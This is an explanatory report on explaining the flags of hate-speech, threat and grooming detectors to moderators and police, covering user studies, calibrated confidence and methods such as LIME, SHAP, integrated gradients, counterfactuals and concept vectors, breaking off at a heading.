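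The analysts liked having the information but struggled with its language. The factors were mostly statistics about past offences, such as how many had occurred within a certain distance and time. One analyst said it would have made sense to be told that an area is unimportant because people with little money live there, can't afford watches, and so don't get burgled. That explanation is plausible but would have misrepresented the model, which relied on the timing and number of earlier burglaries. Some analysts also had trouble with counterfactuals, which state how different data would have changed the prediction. The Court of Justice suggested much the same form of explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

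The language problem should be smaller for short texts, because a reviewer can read the Marcus message and see the word "Friday" in it. The problem returns with detectors like Roblox's Sentinel, which assess chats over time. Other findings apply more directly. One analyst wanted to know why the system had *not* selected an area, and a moderator might also ask why a system flagged one message in a thread but not a worse one. Analysts also still needed to ask the SKALA team some questions, regardless of the information the tool gave them.

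Beer and colleagues also found that explanations create a problem for the organisation. The central unit normally passes on a prediction without the doubts behind it, but an explanation shows those doubts to the analysts, who then have to deal with them. A police force that adds explanations to its flags should decide beforehand who may discard a flag because its grounds look weak.

### Moderators

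In *Design Principles for User Interfaces in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, Meske and Bunde (2022) developed a screen for hate-speech moderators over three rounds, with 641 participants in all. They first interviewed 11 people who had moderated on social media for six months to six and a half years. The first version of the screen showed the comment with the most important words highlighted, a bar chart of those words' weights, a word cloud, a "confidence barometer", and charts of the user's past behaviour.

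The moderators thought the interface showed too much. One saw no value in the bar chart, another found the number of charts overwhelming, and a third said the highlight colours would be annoying during long work sessions. The features they found missing included a record of earlier action against the user and a way to contact that user. Meske and Bunde dropped the bar chart and the word cloud, kept the highlights, and replaced the barometer with a plain label and a percentage. Moderators could also reclassify a comment when they thought the detector was wrong. In the second round, some of the 190 participants asked for an overview of all open cases.

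In the third round, 180 people used the screen with highlighted words and another 180 used it without them. The group with highlights reported much less mental effort and rated the system as more informative and more trustworthy. The experiment didn't measure whether anyone made better decisions, and more trust is an improvement only if the flags are accurate.

In *Exploring Intensities of Hate Speech on Social Media*, Geleta, Eckelt and colleagues (2023) asked 40 volunteers, 34 of them students, to act as moderators. Some used a dashboard that showed highlighted words, similar texts, a confidence barometer and a severity level (from no hate to promoting violence). Among those judging German texts, dashboard users agreed with the suggested label 76% of the time, more than any other group. The researchers take this as a sign that explanations improve decisions. But on the German test texts,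 the detector was right about hate or no hate only 68% of the time, and the severity model was right only 48% of the time. The dashboard users' higher agreement may therefore mean that they accepted more mistakes.

The severity levels look more useful. In English, the volunteers tended to choose harsher penalties for more severe texts (a correlation of about 0.54), although the link was weak in German (0.19). A moderator choosing between deleting a post and banning its author needs to know how bad the post is, as well as which rule it breaks.

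Similar texts can also serve as the main explanation, as in the interface that *Enabling Informational Autonomy through Explanation of Content Moderation* (2022) describes. Showing past decisions on those texts helps moderators decide similar cases consistently. But these examples don't show why the detector flagged the new text unless the detector works by comparing texts.

### What an explanation of abuse should contain

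Mishra, Yannakoudakis and Shutova (2021), in *Modeling Users and Online Communities for Abuse Detection*, start from the nature of abuse instead of from users' wishes. Their position paper proposes that an explanation should:

- give evidence of intent, to separate abuse from humour and sarcasm
- point out the abusive words, including indirect abuse such as comparing people to animals
- identify the target, whether a person or a group
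- bring out any stereotype behind the abuse

The explanation should also show when one of these elements is absent. The elements depend on each other. "You're a pig!" may be a remark about cleanliness or, if the target belongs to certain religions, a slur. A joke that women can't drive may be self-mockery if the writer is a woman who has just had an accident. Mishra and colleagues therefore want detectors to use information about the people involved. They also warn that a detector may learn to treat everything from one gender or race as abusive, and they prefer systems that classify comments rather than users.

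The Marcus message targets Marcus and contains no stereotype. It also contains almost no evidence of intent, and a good explanation would make that clear to the reviewer. For grooming, a change in the conversation over time would be more informative than a stereotype.

Mishra and colleagues propose different explanations for different people. A detector's designers need word scores, which can show that it relies too heavily on one cue, and counterfactuals, which can show where disguised spellings would evade it. Users whose comments a platform has removed need a reason from a fixed list, such as a rule against swearing at other people, with the relevant words highlighted. Highlights alone may not persuade them, and suggesting a politer version could seem paternalistic. When a whole community spreads an abusive view, the platform should explain the stereotype and point to reliable sources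 that refute it.

This scheme doesn't include reviewers, who need something from both of the first two forms. They need to know which rule is at issue, as the user does, and that "Friday" was the main reason for the score, as the designer does.

### Requirements that can be tested

The table restates the users' requests and the proposals of Mishra and colleagues as seven requirements that a buyer can test, because a buyer can't check whether a tool meets a requirement such as "Explain the flag clearly."

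| Requirement | For the Marcus message | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The passage | "Friday" raised the score most | Deleting the marked words lowers the score more than deleting an equal number of other words |
| The rule broken | Possibly the rule against threats of violence | Trained moderators who haven't seen the explanation choose the same rule |
| The target | Marcus | The answer matches the target that people identify, including "none" |
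| The surrounding conversation | The messages before and after, with any earlier action against the sender | Reviewers reach the same decision as others who have read the whole conversation |
| Calibrated confidence | Between 1 and 2 in 100 such flags are right | At each level of confidence, the stated share of flags turns out to be right |
| What the detector did not see | It read one message and knows nothing about the boys' friendship | The statement matches a log of the detector's input |
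| A way to record disagreement | "Joke between friends" | An auditor can later find the flag, the explanation and the reviewer's reason for overruling it |

Investigators' comments to Nowack and colleagues about context imply that they need to know what information the detector lacked, though nobody in the interviews explicitly asked for this. One investigator also worried that AI might miss information that a person would need to assess. Bunde (2021), in *AI-Assisted and Explainable Hate Speech Detection for Social Media Moderators*, notes that algorithms lack knowledge of cultural and social structures. A detector's makers can't list all the information it lacks, but they can state which messages, images and account details they gave it.

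The requirement to record disagreement has firmer support. One investigator was happy to spend time explaining why they had changed the tool's output, and another was willing to give feedback to improve it.

*Fundamental considerations for the use of explainable AI in law enforcement* (Zocholl, Stampouli and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Europol's Innovation Lab, lists eleven qualities of a good explanation. Some conflict, such as being simple and including all relevant information. Another quality, that the same text should produce the same explanation each time, is easy to test.

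The requirements can also conflict with the reviewer's welfare. The investigators hoped a tool would spare them some distressing material, but showing the surrounding conversation exposes them to more. A summary would reduce the exposure, though the reviewer would then have to trust it. A sensible compromise is to show the nearest messages and let the reviewer open the rest.

### Calibrated confidence

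A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the detector is right. Of all the flags that show 70% confidence, about 70% should turn out to be correct. In symbols, for every confidence level $p$ that the reviewer might see,

$$P(\text{flag is right} \mid \text{confidence shown} = p) = p.$$

The platform in the earlier example had 10,090 flags a day, of which 90 were right. Suppose they divide by score as follows:

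| Detector's score | Flags | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 to 0.90 | 8,000 | 10 | 0.1% |
| 0.90 to 0.98 | 2,000 | 30 | 1.5% |
| Above 0.98 | 90 | 50 | 56% |

The Marcus message scored 0.91, but only 1.5% of the flags in that band are right. A reviewer who reads the score as "91% likely to be a threat" badly overestimates the likelihood. Investigators asked for a tool that shows when a flag is uncertain. A calibrated display would do that by showing 1.5%, while the raw score makes every flag look fairly certain because all of them score above 0.80.

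Engineers often summarise the problem as the expected calibration error,

$$\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert a_b - c_b \rvert,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of flags in band $b$, $N$ is the total, $a_b$ is the share that are right and $c_b$ is the average score. If the average scores in the three bands are 0.85, 0.93 and 0.99, the error is about 0.86. On average, the score overstates the chance that a flag is right by 86 percentage points.

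Calibration alone isn't enough, because a display that showed 0.9% on every flag would be calibrated overall but wouldn't help anyone choose between flags. With the bands, a reviewer who spent a minute on each flag could read the top 90 in an hour and a half and find 50 of the 90 people in danger. The other 40 are spread over 10,000 flags.

The figures have to come from real flags. On a test set in which half the messages are harmful, the same detector's flags would be right 99.9% of the time, and a display based on that result would mislead reviewers. People who can't see the score should judge a random sample of flags, because seeing the score may influence their judgements. The sample also has to be large, because only about three of 200 flags from the middle band would be right, which is too few for a precise estimate. A police force with few flags might do better with a verbal scale.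 Nowack and colleagues mention the "probability yardstick" that intelligence analysts use, which runs from "remote chance" to "almost certain".

A language model that returns only a label gives the reviewer no confidence score. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) tested such a model on UK police incident logs. Anyone who ran it once and accepted the label would wrongly flag some cases and miss others, without knowing which. Running the model several times on the same log and counting how often the label changes gives a rough measure of confidence. This measure also needs to be checked against real outcomes, because a model can make the same mistake every time.

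### Where police and platforms differ

A moderator makes many quick decisions, and the platform wants different moderators to treat similar posts alike. Fixed lists of rules and severity levels suit this work, and so does an overview of the queue. Moderators can record disagreement with a flag by picking a reason from a list, which takes seconds and lets the platform count how often each reason comes up.

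An investigator spends longer on each case than a moderator and may have to defend the decision in court or disclose the material to the defence. The police therefore need to keep the original text, the version of the detector, and the explanation exactly as the officer saw it. An officer who disagrees with a flag should record that in a sentence or two rather than only choosing "not a threat" from a list, because a lawyer reading the file two years later would learn little from that label.

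Moderators and investigators also use confidence differently. A platform can use it to put the 90 strongest flags at the top of the queue, and about half of them will be correct. An investigator has to make a decision about one person, but the 56% describes a group of flags. It can justify reading the conversation first, but it can't replace the content of the conversation.

The sender's history is useful to moderators and investigators but can also prejudice them. Moderators asked for it, and it matters when they choose a penalty. But a moderator who sees three earlier bans before reading an ambiguous message may read it as a threat because of the bans alone. Designers could show the history only after the reviewer has made a first judgement of the message, unless the reviewer needs the earlier messages to understand it.

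### What interviews cannot show

The participants in these studies are not a representative sample of reviewers. A senior manager chose the three teams that Nowack and colleagues approached, and the researchers were helping to build the system they asked about. Asking people which explanation they prefer also assumes that they accept the system. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), a study of predictive policing with retired officers and lay users, challenges that assumption in its title.

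People may also ask for things that don't help them. *‘Just like I thought’* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) studied how police officers respond to AI recommendations. According to Beer and colleagues, officers tended to accept recommendations that matched their intuition and rarely changed their minds about the others, even with an explanation. An officer who calls an explanation useful may therefore mean only that it matched their own view. Zocholl and colleagues warn that fluent or impressive explanations can also lead people to accept wrong outputs. They suggest making readers think harder by giving them several partial explanations to piece together, though the moderators who complained about too many charts would probably dislike this.

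*Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet* (2025), which draws on research at the Dutch police's AI lab, proposes that an explanation should ideally give officers grounds to follow a recommendation, reject it or cross-check it. Interviews can show whether officers noticed and understood those grounds. To find out whether officers then rejected the incorrect flags, researchers have to test them on flags already known to be correct or incorrect and count the mistakes.

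## Word scores, counterfactuals and concepts for explaining an existing detector

Reviewers want to see the passage that raised a score, and engineers can look for that passage without retraining the detector. The most common method is attribution, which scores each word by its contribution to the detector's output. Other methods search for a small edit that would remove the flag, or measure how the detector responds to a general idea such as dehumanisation (describing people as animals, vermin or disease).

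To see how the methods differ, suppose a detector scores the sentence "immigrants are parasites" and ignores the word "are". If an engineer blanks out the other two words, the score is 0.05. The score is 0.35 with only "immigrants" left in, 0.45 with only "parasites", and 0.95 with both. At a threshold of 0.80, the detector flags only the full sentence. An attribution has to divide the 0.90 rise from 0.05 to 0.95 between the two words.

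### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It approximates the detector in the neighbourhood of one text with a model simple enough for people to read. For a flagged message, the software:

1. makes many copies of the message and deletes a random selection of words from each
2. runs the detector on every copy
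3. gives each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original
4. picks a handful of words and fits a linear model that predicts the detector's scores from which of those words are present

Write $z$ for a copy, with $z_i = 1$ if it still contains word $i$ and $0$ if not. LIME chooses the numbers $w_i$ that minimise

$$\sum_z \pi(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z)\bigr)^2, \qquad g(z) = w_0 + \sum_i w_i z_i, \qquad \pi(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/s^2},$$

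where $f$ is the detector's score, $D$ is the distance between the copy and the original message $x$, and $s$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The $w_i$ are the word scores.

The invented sentence has only four versions. If the full sentence has a weight of 1, each one-word version 0.5 and the blank version 0.1, LIME gives "immigrants" 0.46 and "parasites" 0.56. These add up to 1.02, which is more than the rise of 0.90 they should explain. The fitted line also predicts an impossible score of −0.08 for the blank sentence, because that version had so little weight. With equal weights, the word scores would be 0.40 and 0.50, so the result depends partly on a setting that the engineer chose.

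LIME needs only the detector's output for each copy, and a label without a score is enough. A police force could therefore run it on a product whose vendor keeps the model secret, as long as the vendor allows enough queries. Ribeiro and colleagues reported that an explanation using 5,000 copies took under three seconds on a laptop for a model made of 1,000 decision trees, whereas explaining one prediction of a large image network took about ten minutes. If the detector is a large language model, 5,000 copies would mean 5,000 prompts for one flag.

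Because the deletions are random, two runs on the same message can produce different scores. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines the uncertainty in fitting LIME's simple model and warns users not to overlook it. A detector's behavior may also be so nonlinear around a message that no linear model fits it well. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the detector's scores on the altered copies and showing that figure to the user, which a buyer could reasonably demand.

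LIME is good at exposing cues like "Friday" in the Marcus message. Ribeiro and colleagues used it to explain a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on posts it had not trained on. The classifier's most important words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers, a problem that the accuracy figure did not reveal. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

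### SHAP

Game theorists have a standard way to share a payoff among players who earned it together, called the Shapley value. It adds the players one at a time, records how much each one adds on arrival, and averages over every possible order. For the invented sentence there are two orders:

| Order | Added by "immigrants" | Added by "parasites" |
|---|---|---|
| "immigrants" first | 0.35 − 0.05 = 0.30 | 0.95 − 0.35 = 0.60 |
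| "parasites" first | 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.50 | 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.40 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The contributions sum to exactly 0.90. For a message with a set $F$ of $M$ words, the contribution of word $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr],$$

where $f(S)$ is the score when only the words in $S$ remain. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words in $S$ come before word $i$.

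*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a family of explanation methods built on this formula. The paper proved that, among all methods that add up one number per word, only the Shapley values have three properties together. First, the numbers and the score for the blank text sum to the detector's output. Second, a word that is absent gets zero. Third, if a detector changes so that a word adds at least as much as before in every context, the word's contribution doesn't fall. LIME with its usual weights can break the first and third properties, as the total of 1.02 illustrates.

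Lundberg and Lee also found weights that make LIME's regression return the Shapley values. A copy that keeps $k$ of the $M$ words gets the weight

$$\pi(k) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{k}\,k\,(M-k)}.$$

This version, Kernel SHAP, also needs only the detector's scores. The exact calculation requires running the detector on $2^M$ versions of a text with $M$ words, which is 16,384 versions for the 14-word Marcus message and over a billion for a 30-word text. In practice, the software runs the detector on a sample of these versions. According to *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), the SHAP software also offers Partition SHAP, which needs about $M^2$ runs, or 196 for the Marcus message.

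The formula doesn't specify what it means for a word to be absent. Lundberg and Lee define $f(S)$ as the detector's average score over texts that contain the words in $S$, which nobody can compute exactly. Approximations often treat the words as independent, although in real sentences they aren't. Software for text may instead delete the word or replace it with a mask, and the detector may score the broken sentence oddly. Two engineers who handle absent words differently can get different Shapley values from the same detector.

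### What the word scores hide

The contributions 0.40 and 0.50 fit several very different detectors:

| Detector | Neither word | "immigrants" alone | "parasites" alone | Both | Contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.40 and 0.50 |
| Adding | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.40 and 0.50 |
| Combining | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.40 and 0.50 |

The adding detector treats each word as bad in itself and sums the two. The combining detector barely reacts to either word alone but reacts strongly when someone calls immigrants parasites, which is much closer to what a hate-speech detector should do. A reviewer who sees only the contributions can't tell them apart. The missing quantity is the interaction, meaning the part of the rise that occurs only when both words are present:

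$$f(\text{both}) - f(\text{immigrants}) - f(\text{parasites}) + f(\text{neither}).$$

It is 0.20 for the original detector, 0 for the adding one and 0.80 for the combining one.

The score for "immigrants" on its own matters more to an auditor than the word's contribution of 0.40. In the original detector, naming the group raises the score by 0.30 even if the post says nothing hateful about it. A harmless post about immigrants opening a bakery might start much nearer the threshold than the same post about dentists. In the combining detector, the group's name alone adds nothing. Its contribution is still 0.40 because the insult needs a target, which is not a sign of bias. An interface could show the word's score on its own next to its contribution, and this would take one extra run of the detector.

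A single sentence can only suggest a bias, so the next step is to test the detector on harmless texts that mention the group. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, tested a detector they had made by training BERT, a widely used encoder, on posts from Gab, a social network with a high rate of hate speech. They measured each word's importance by masking it, replacing the words around it with likely alternatives, and averaging the fall in the score. "Muslim", "Mexican" and "Jews" were among the 20 most important words. They then ran the detector on 12,500 *New York Times* articles that mentioned such groups and that they assumed contained no hate speech. It flagged 22% of them, including one with a passage saying that for many Africans the most threatening ethnic hatred is "black against black".

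Kennedy and colleagues tried two remedies. Removing 25 group names from all the texts cut the false flags to 10%. But the detector then got worse at finding hate on Gab, and its F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of hate that it catches, fell from 68 to 63. In the other remedy, the researchers kept the names and added a penalty during training,

$$\alpha \sum_{w} \phi(w)^2,$$

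where the sum runs over the group names in a post and $\phi(w)$ is the importance of each name. A strong penalty also cut the false flags to 10%, with an F1 of 67. A weaker one cut them to 17%, with an F1 of about 70. Differences of a point or two mean little here, because the original detector's F1 varied by about three points between training runs. The result does fit the invented example, in which a detector needs the group's name to recognise the insult but shouldn't treat the name as an insult.

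### Integrated gradients

An engineer with access to the detector's internals can compute word scores faster by using the gradient. The gradient of a neural network measures how fast the score changes as each input number changes slightly, and one backward pass computes it for every word at once. But the gradient at the message itself can mislead. Once a detector's score has reached 0.99, it may have levelled off, so that a slight change to any word makes almost no difference. Every word then gets a score near zero, even though together the words raised the output from near zero to 0.99.

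Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, dealt with this by adding up gradients on the way to the message. An encoder represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding. The method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline $x'$ in which all these numbers are zero, moves in a straight line to the real message $x$, and computes the gradient at each step. For input number $i$ and detector $F$,

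$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

A word's score is the sum of the values for all the numbers in its embedding. The word scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, the rise in the detector's output from the baseline to the message.

Software approximates the integral with a sum. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the true rise, and they advise developers to check the total and add steps if it is off. The amount of computation hardly depends on the number of words, a large advantage over exact Shapley values. But running the method requires the model's weights, so a police force that rents a detector needs the vendor to run it for them.

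One problem with the baseline is that an embedding full of zeros doesn't correspond to any text. Sundararajan and colleagues defend it by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zero represents a word with no importance. They also acknowledge that the method doesn't address interactions between inputs, so it can hide the same things as SHAP. If the invented detector's score varied smoothly between its four known values, as $0.05 + 0.30a + 0.40b + 0.20ab$ for amounts $a$ and $b$ of the two words, integrated gradients would also return 0.40 and 0.50.

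Integrated gradients and the Shapley value don't always agree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs. When the inputs rise from 0 and 0 to 1 and 3, the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients credits the first input with the whole rise, because it is the smaller one throughout. The Shapley value splits the credit equally, because raising either input alone leaves the output at 0. Both methods have proofs of uniqueness, so the proofs don't settle which to use, and Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one answer. A platform should at least record which method produced the highlights its reviewers saw.

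### Attention weights

Many language models compute attention weights as they process text. A layer uses these weights, which sum to 1, to average the words' representations. Developers can display the weights with almost no extra work, and a word with a large weight looks like a reason for the flag.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this reading on LSTMs, an older type of network that processes words in sequence. On their classification tasks, the average rank correlation between the attention weights and gradient-based importance ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, where 1 means perfect agreement. They could also change the weights drastically without changing the result. For one negative film review, the model's attention was on "waste". Jain and Wallace moved it to other words, including "was", and the output stayed at 0.01.

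Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations Jain and Wallace had found but not their second experiment. In that experiment, Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights separately for each text, either by shuffling them at random or by running an automated search for different ones. The rest of the network had learned to work with the original weights and was left unchanged. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that finding other weights that give the same output shows only that attention provides *an* explanation rather than *the* explanation. When they trained complete networks to use different attention, the weights differed less from the originals than in Jain and Wallace's experiment. They also passed both sets of weights to a simpler model. For predicting diabetes from hospital records, this model had an F1 of 0.75 with the original weights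 and 0.50 with the alternative ones, so the original weights carried information about which words mattered. For anaemia, it had an F1 of 0.93 with either set.

The 2023 survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* predicted that the dispute over attention would not end soon. Reviewers of flags don't need to wait for a resolution. They need to know which words changed the score, and even defenders of attention don't promise that its weights show this. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that a word can influence an LSTM's output through routes other than attention. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (2022), Akula and Zhu ran experiments with people, using only tasks where attention agrees well with measured importance, and still concluded that attention was unsuitable for increasing people's trust and reliance. A platform that can run LIME or SHAP has little reason to show attention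 weights instead.

### SHAP and integrated gradients on one toxicity classifier

Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, applied SHAP and integrated gradients to the same detector, a RoBERTa encoder they trained on 20,000 comments from news websites. It classified 94% of 4,000 test comments correctly, but only 316 of those comments were toxic, so a detector that never flagged anything would have been right 92% of the time. RoBERTa flagged 314 comments, of which 196 were toxic, and missed the other 120 toxic comments.

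SHAP concentrated the score on a few explicit words, such as insults, which made its explanations clear when the flag was right. When the flag was wrong, SHAP occasionally highlighted a single swear word or political term that was harmless in context. Integrated gradients spread the score over many words. Dhara and Sheth conclude that this method captures more context but is harder for people to read.

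Dhara and Sheth's evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion, because they compared selected examples and didn't test which method reflected the detector better. Scores spread over many words could come from a detector that uses context, but they could also be noise. The word-by-word scores they list for integrated gradients come from a harmless comment that the detector correctly passed, and the top eight words include "to" and "http", which are hard to interpret as context. *Exploring the Plausibility of Hate and Counter Speech Detectors with Explainable AI* (Böck, Slijepčević and Zeppelzauer, 2024) did run a deletion test, in which LIME outperformed both integrated gradients and an attention-based method. The safer finding from Dhara and Sheth is that the choice of method changes which words a moderator sees highlighted, even though the detector and its score stay the same.

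### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation is the smallest edit that changes the outcome. In the notation of *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (2024), adapted to a flag with threshold $t$, it is the text $x'$ that solves

$$\min_{x'} d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') < t,$$

where $d$ measures the size of the edit. For the Marcus message, deleting "Friday" is enough, but deleting the second sentence isn't. A user can understand this without knowing what a word score is.

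Searching for deletions takes little computation and requires only the detector's output. The Marcus message has 14 possible one-word deletions and 91 possible two-word deletions. Rewording is harder because the new text should still read like something a person would write, and a program has to generate candidates and run the detector on each.

There is often more than one smallest edit. In the invented sentence, blanking either word removes the flag. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) reports a more troubling case, though it concerns toxic text written by language models rather than flags on users. One model, given the start of a sentence about Hillary, produced a toxic continuation in 19 of 100 runs. Masking any one of "suspect", "Hillary" or "just" reduced that to 0. All three results accurately describe the model's behaviour, but few people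 would accept "just" as a reason. A platform that always displayed the most sensible edit would therefore make the model look more reasonable than it is.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Conceptualization of "Fair Explanation"*, tried counterfactuals on tweets that a detector had flagged as hatred of Asian people. Software for generating edits distorted the tweets or produced nonsense, and ChatGPT changed them too much. The researchers instead wrote two edits per tweet by hand and used one that removed the flag. For one of the 13 tweets, neither edit removed it.

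Counterfactual edits that removed the flag didn't always remove the hate. One tweet insulted Chinese people as cowardly losers and ended with the hashtag "#ChineseVirus". Deleting the hashtag was enough for the detector to pass the tweet, though the insult remained. This edit accurately and usefully exposes the detector's dependence on hashtags, but it is a poor guide to what counts as hateful. In an experiment with 283 people across three groups, those who saw counterfactuals came to agree with biased statements about Asians slightly more than those who saw no explanation. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that people may have taken the edited tweets as acceptable. Giving such an edit to the sender would also show them how to post the same insult without another flag.

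Auditors can use edits more safely. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) describes rewriting comments to remove references to a particular group, then comparing the scores from Perspective, a widely used toxicity detector. This method tracks the change in score even when neither version crosses a threshold. An auditor of the invented detector could replace "immigrants" with "people" in thousands of harmless posts and see whether the scores fall.

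### Concepts inside the detector

Word scores apply only to the words of one message. A platform may instead want to know whether its detector responds to dehumanisation in general, whichever animal or disease the writer compares people to. An encoder represents a text as a list of numbers, the vector $h$, and texts with similar meanings tend to have vectors that point in similar directions. Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), a method that began in image recognition, looks for the direction that corresponds to an idea.

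An engineer collects sentences that compare people to vermin or disease, together with a set of random sentences, and runs both sets through the encoder. A simple linear classifier then learns to separate the two groups of $h$. The direction $v$ at right angles to its boundary points towards dehumanisation. The detector's sensitivity to the concept for a text $x$ is

$$S(x) = \nabla \ell\bigl(h(x)\bigr) \cdot v,$$

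where $\ell$ is the detector's output before the last step squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. If $S(x)$ is positive, pushing the text slightly towards dehumanisation raises the score. In the simplest encoder, where $\ell = w \cdot h + b$, the sensitivity is $w \cdot v$ for every text. Detectors with further layers can respond to the concept in some texts and not in others.

Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2023) used the method in *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships* to compare three public abuse classifiers named after their training data: Civil Comments, Jigsaw and TweetEval. The concept they tested was describing a protected group with words for disgust or anger. This often signals abuse, but it also occurs in non-abusive sentences like "You have to stop calling them disgusting". They measured how often the concept raised the score across 2,000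 tweets, and by how much on average.

The concept raised the score of every tweet for both Jigsaw and TweetEval. The average size of the effect for Jigsaw was 0.04, no more than for random concepts, but for TweetEval it was 0.15, compared with 0.01 for random concepts. This suggests that the concept overrides the rest of the sentence in TweetEval's scoring. A separate test with 140 hateful sentences and 140 that objected to hate supported this result. Averaged over all possible thresholds, TweetEval sorted them with 50% accuracy, the same as chance. The other two detectors reached about 60%, which is also poor.

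The method requires access to the detector's inner layers and someone to supply good examples of the concept. Nejadgholi and colleagues advise using the numbers only to compare classifiers, not as absolute scores. They also caution that a classifier with a clean result may still have flaws. The method offers little to a reviewer with one message, because it describes a tendency of the detector across many texts.

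Sparse autoencoders look for concepts that nobody named in advance. Individual units in a neural network often respond to several unrelated things. As *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains, a sparse autoencoder converts the network's internal numbers $h$ into a much longer list $a$, in which most entries are zero, and then reconstructs $h$ from it:

$$a = \text{ReLU}(W_1 h + b_1), \qquad \hat h = W_2 a + b_2.$$

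ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises $\lVert h - \hat h \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert a \rVert_1$, where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second keeps most entries of $a$ at zero. Each entry, called a feature, then tends to respond to one recognisable thing.

*Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025) applied existing autoencoders to abusive language. The researchers fed in profane and derogatory terms, noted which features responded most strongly and most often, and discarded irrelevant ones by hand. This left three to eight features per layer for each selection method. They aimed to make language models write less toxic text, not to explain flags, but a reviewer's screen could in principle show "compares people to pests" as an active feature. Someone would first need to check the label, because people or language models write the labels and a plausible one can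 be wrong. An engineer would also need to switch the feature off and rerun the detector, because a feature can be active without affecting the score.

### Implied hate, irony and grooming

Word scores work best when the harm lies in particular words. When the harm is implied, the detector may not flag the text at all, leaving no flag to explain. Nejadgholi, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2022), in *Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors*, tested general abuse classifiers on two sets of tweets about East Asians and COVID-19. In one set, 85% of the abusive tweets were openly abusive, and the classifiers' F1 was between 0.65 and 0.69. In the other, only 8% of the abusive tweets in the sample they checked were openly abusive, and F1 was between 0.27 and 0.29. The classifiers missed tweets such as "the chinavirus is a biological attack initiated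 by china", and a moderator who looks only at explained flags will not see these misses.

Even when the detector flags implied hate, the hate may not be in any single word. Kennedy and colleagues quote a Gab post that says Donald Trump was criticised for using a vulgar insult about Haiti, El Salvador and Africa, then adds, "He was simply speaking the truth." The first sentence could come from a news report. The prejudice is in the endorsement, which contains no offensive word. Highlighting the vulgar word or "Haiti" would also give the moderator a reason to delete a news report containing that first sentence.

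Word scores can at least reveal when a detector has missed irony. In *ferret*, Attanasio, Pastor and colleagues (2022) ran a sentiment classifier on "Great movie for a great nap!", which it rated 92% likely to be positive. SHAP gave each "great" a contribution of 0.35 and "nap" a contribution of zero, so a reader can see that the model ignored the word on which the joke depends. LIME gave each "great" a negative score and "nap" a positive one, and a reader with only those scores would have been confused. Dhara and Sheth found a similar failure in a comment that sarcastically called Hillary Clinton a "Lady" who enjoys looking down on "us poor, deplorable masses". Their detector flagged the comment as toxic, but the people who labelled it had not considered it toxic.

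Grooming is harder still, because the evidence lies in how a conversation develops, and most research doesn't study whole conversations. Kiritchenko and colleagues limited their survey of abuse detection to individual utterances, though they noted early work on conversations. Suppose a detector scores a month of chat at 0.90 because an adult sent 30 messages that each encouraged a child to keep secrets, and would score it at 0.05 without them. If the messages are interchangeable, neither deleting single messages nor computing Shapley values would help an investigator. Deleting any one message may not change the score, since 29 others remain. The Shapley value divides the rise of 0.85 equally, which gives each message a contribution of less than 0.03.

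Larger units work better. The engineer can delete a whole week of chat, or all the requests for secrecy together, and see how far the score falls. With four weeks as the units, the exact Shapley calculation requires only 16 runs. The result would still not show the order of events, such as friendly talk, then secrecy, then a request to meet. LIME usually records only whether each word is present in a text, so it discards order too. An investigator needs a timeline with the actual messages, and can use the scores to help decide which weeks to read first.

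### Choosing a method

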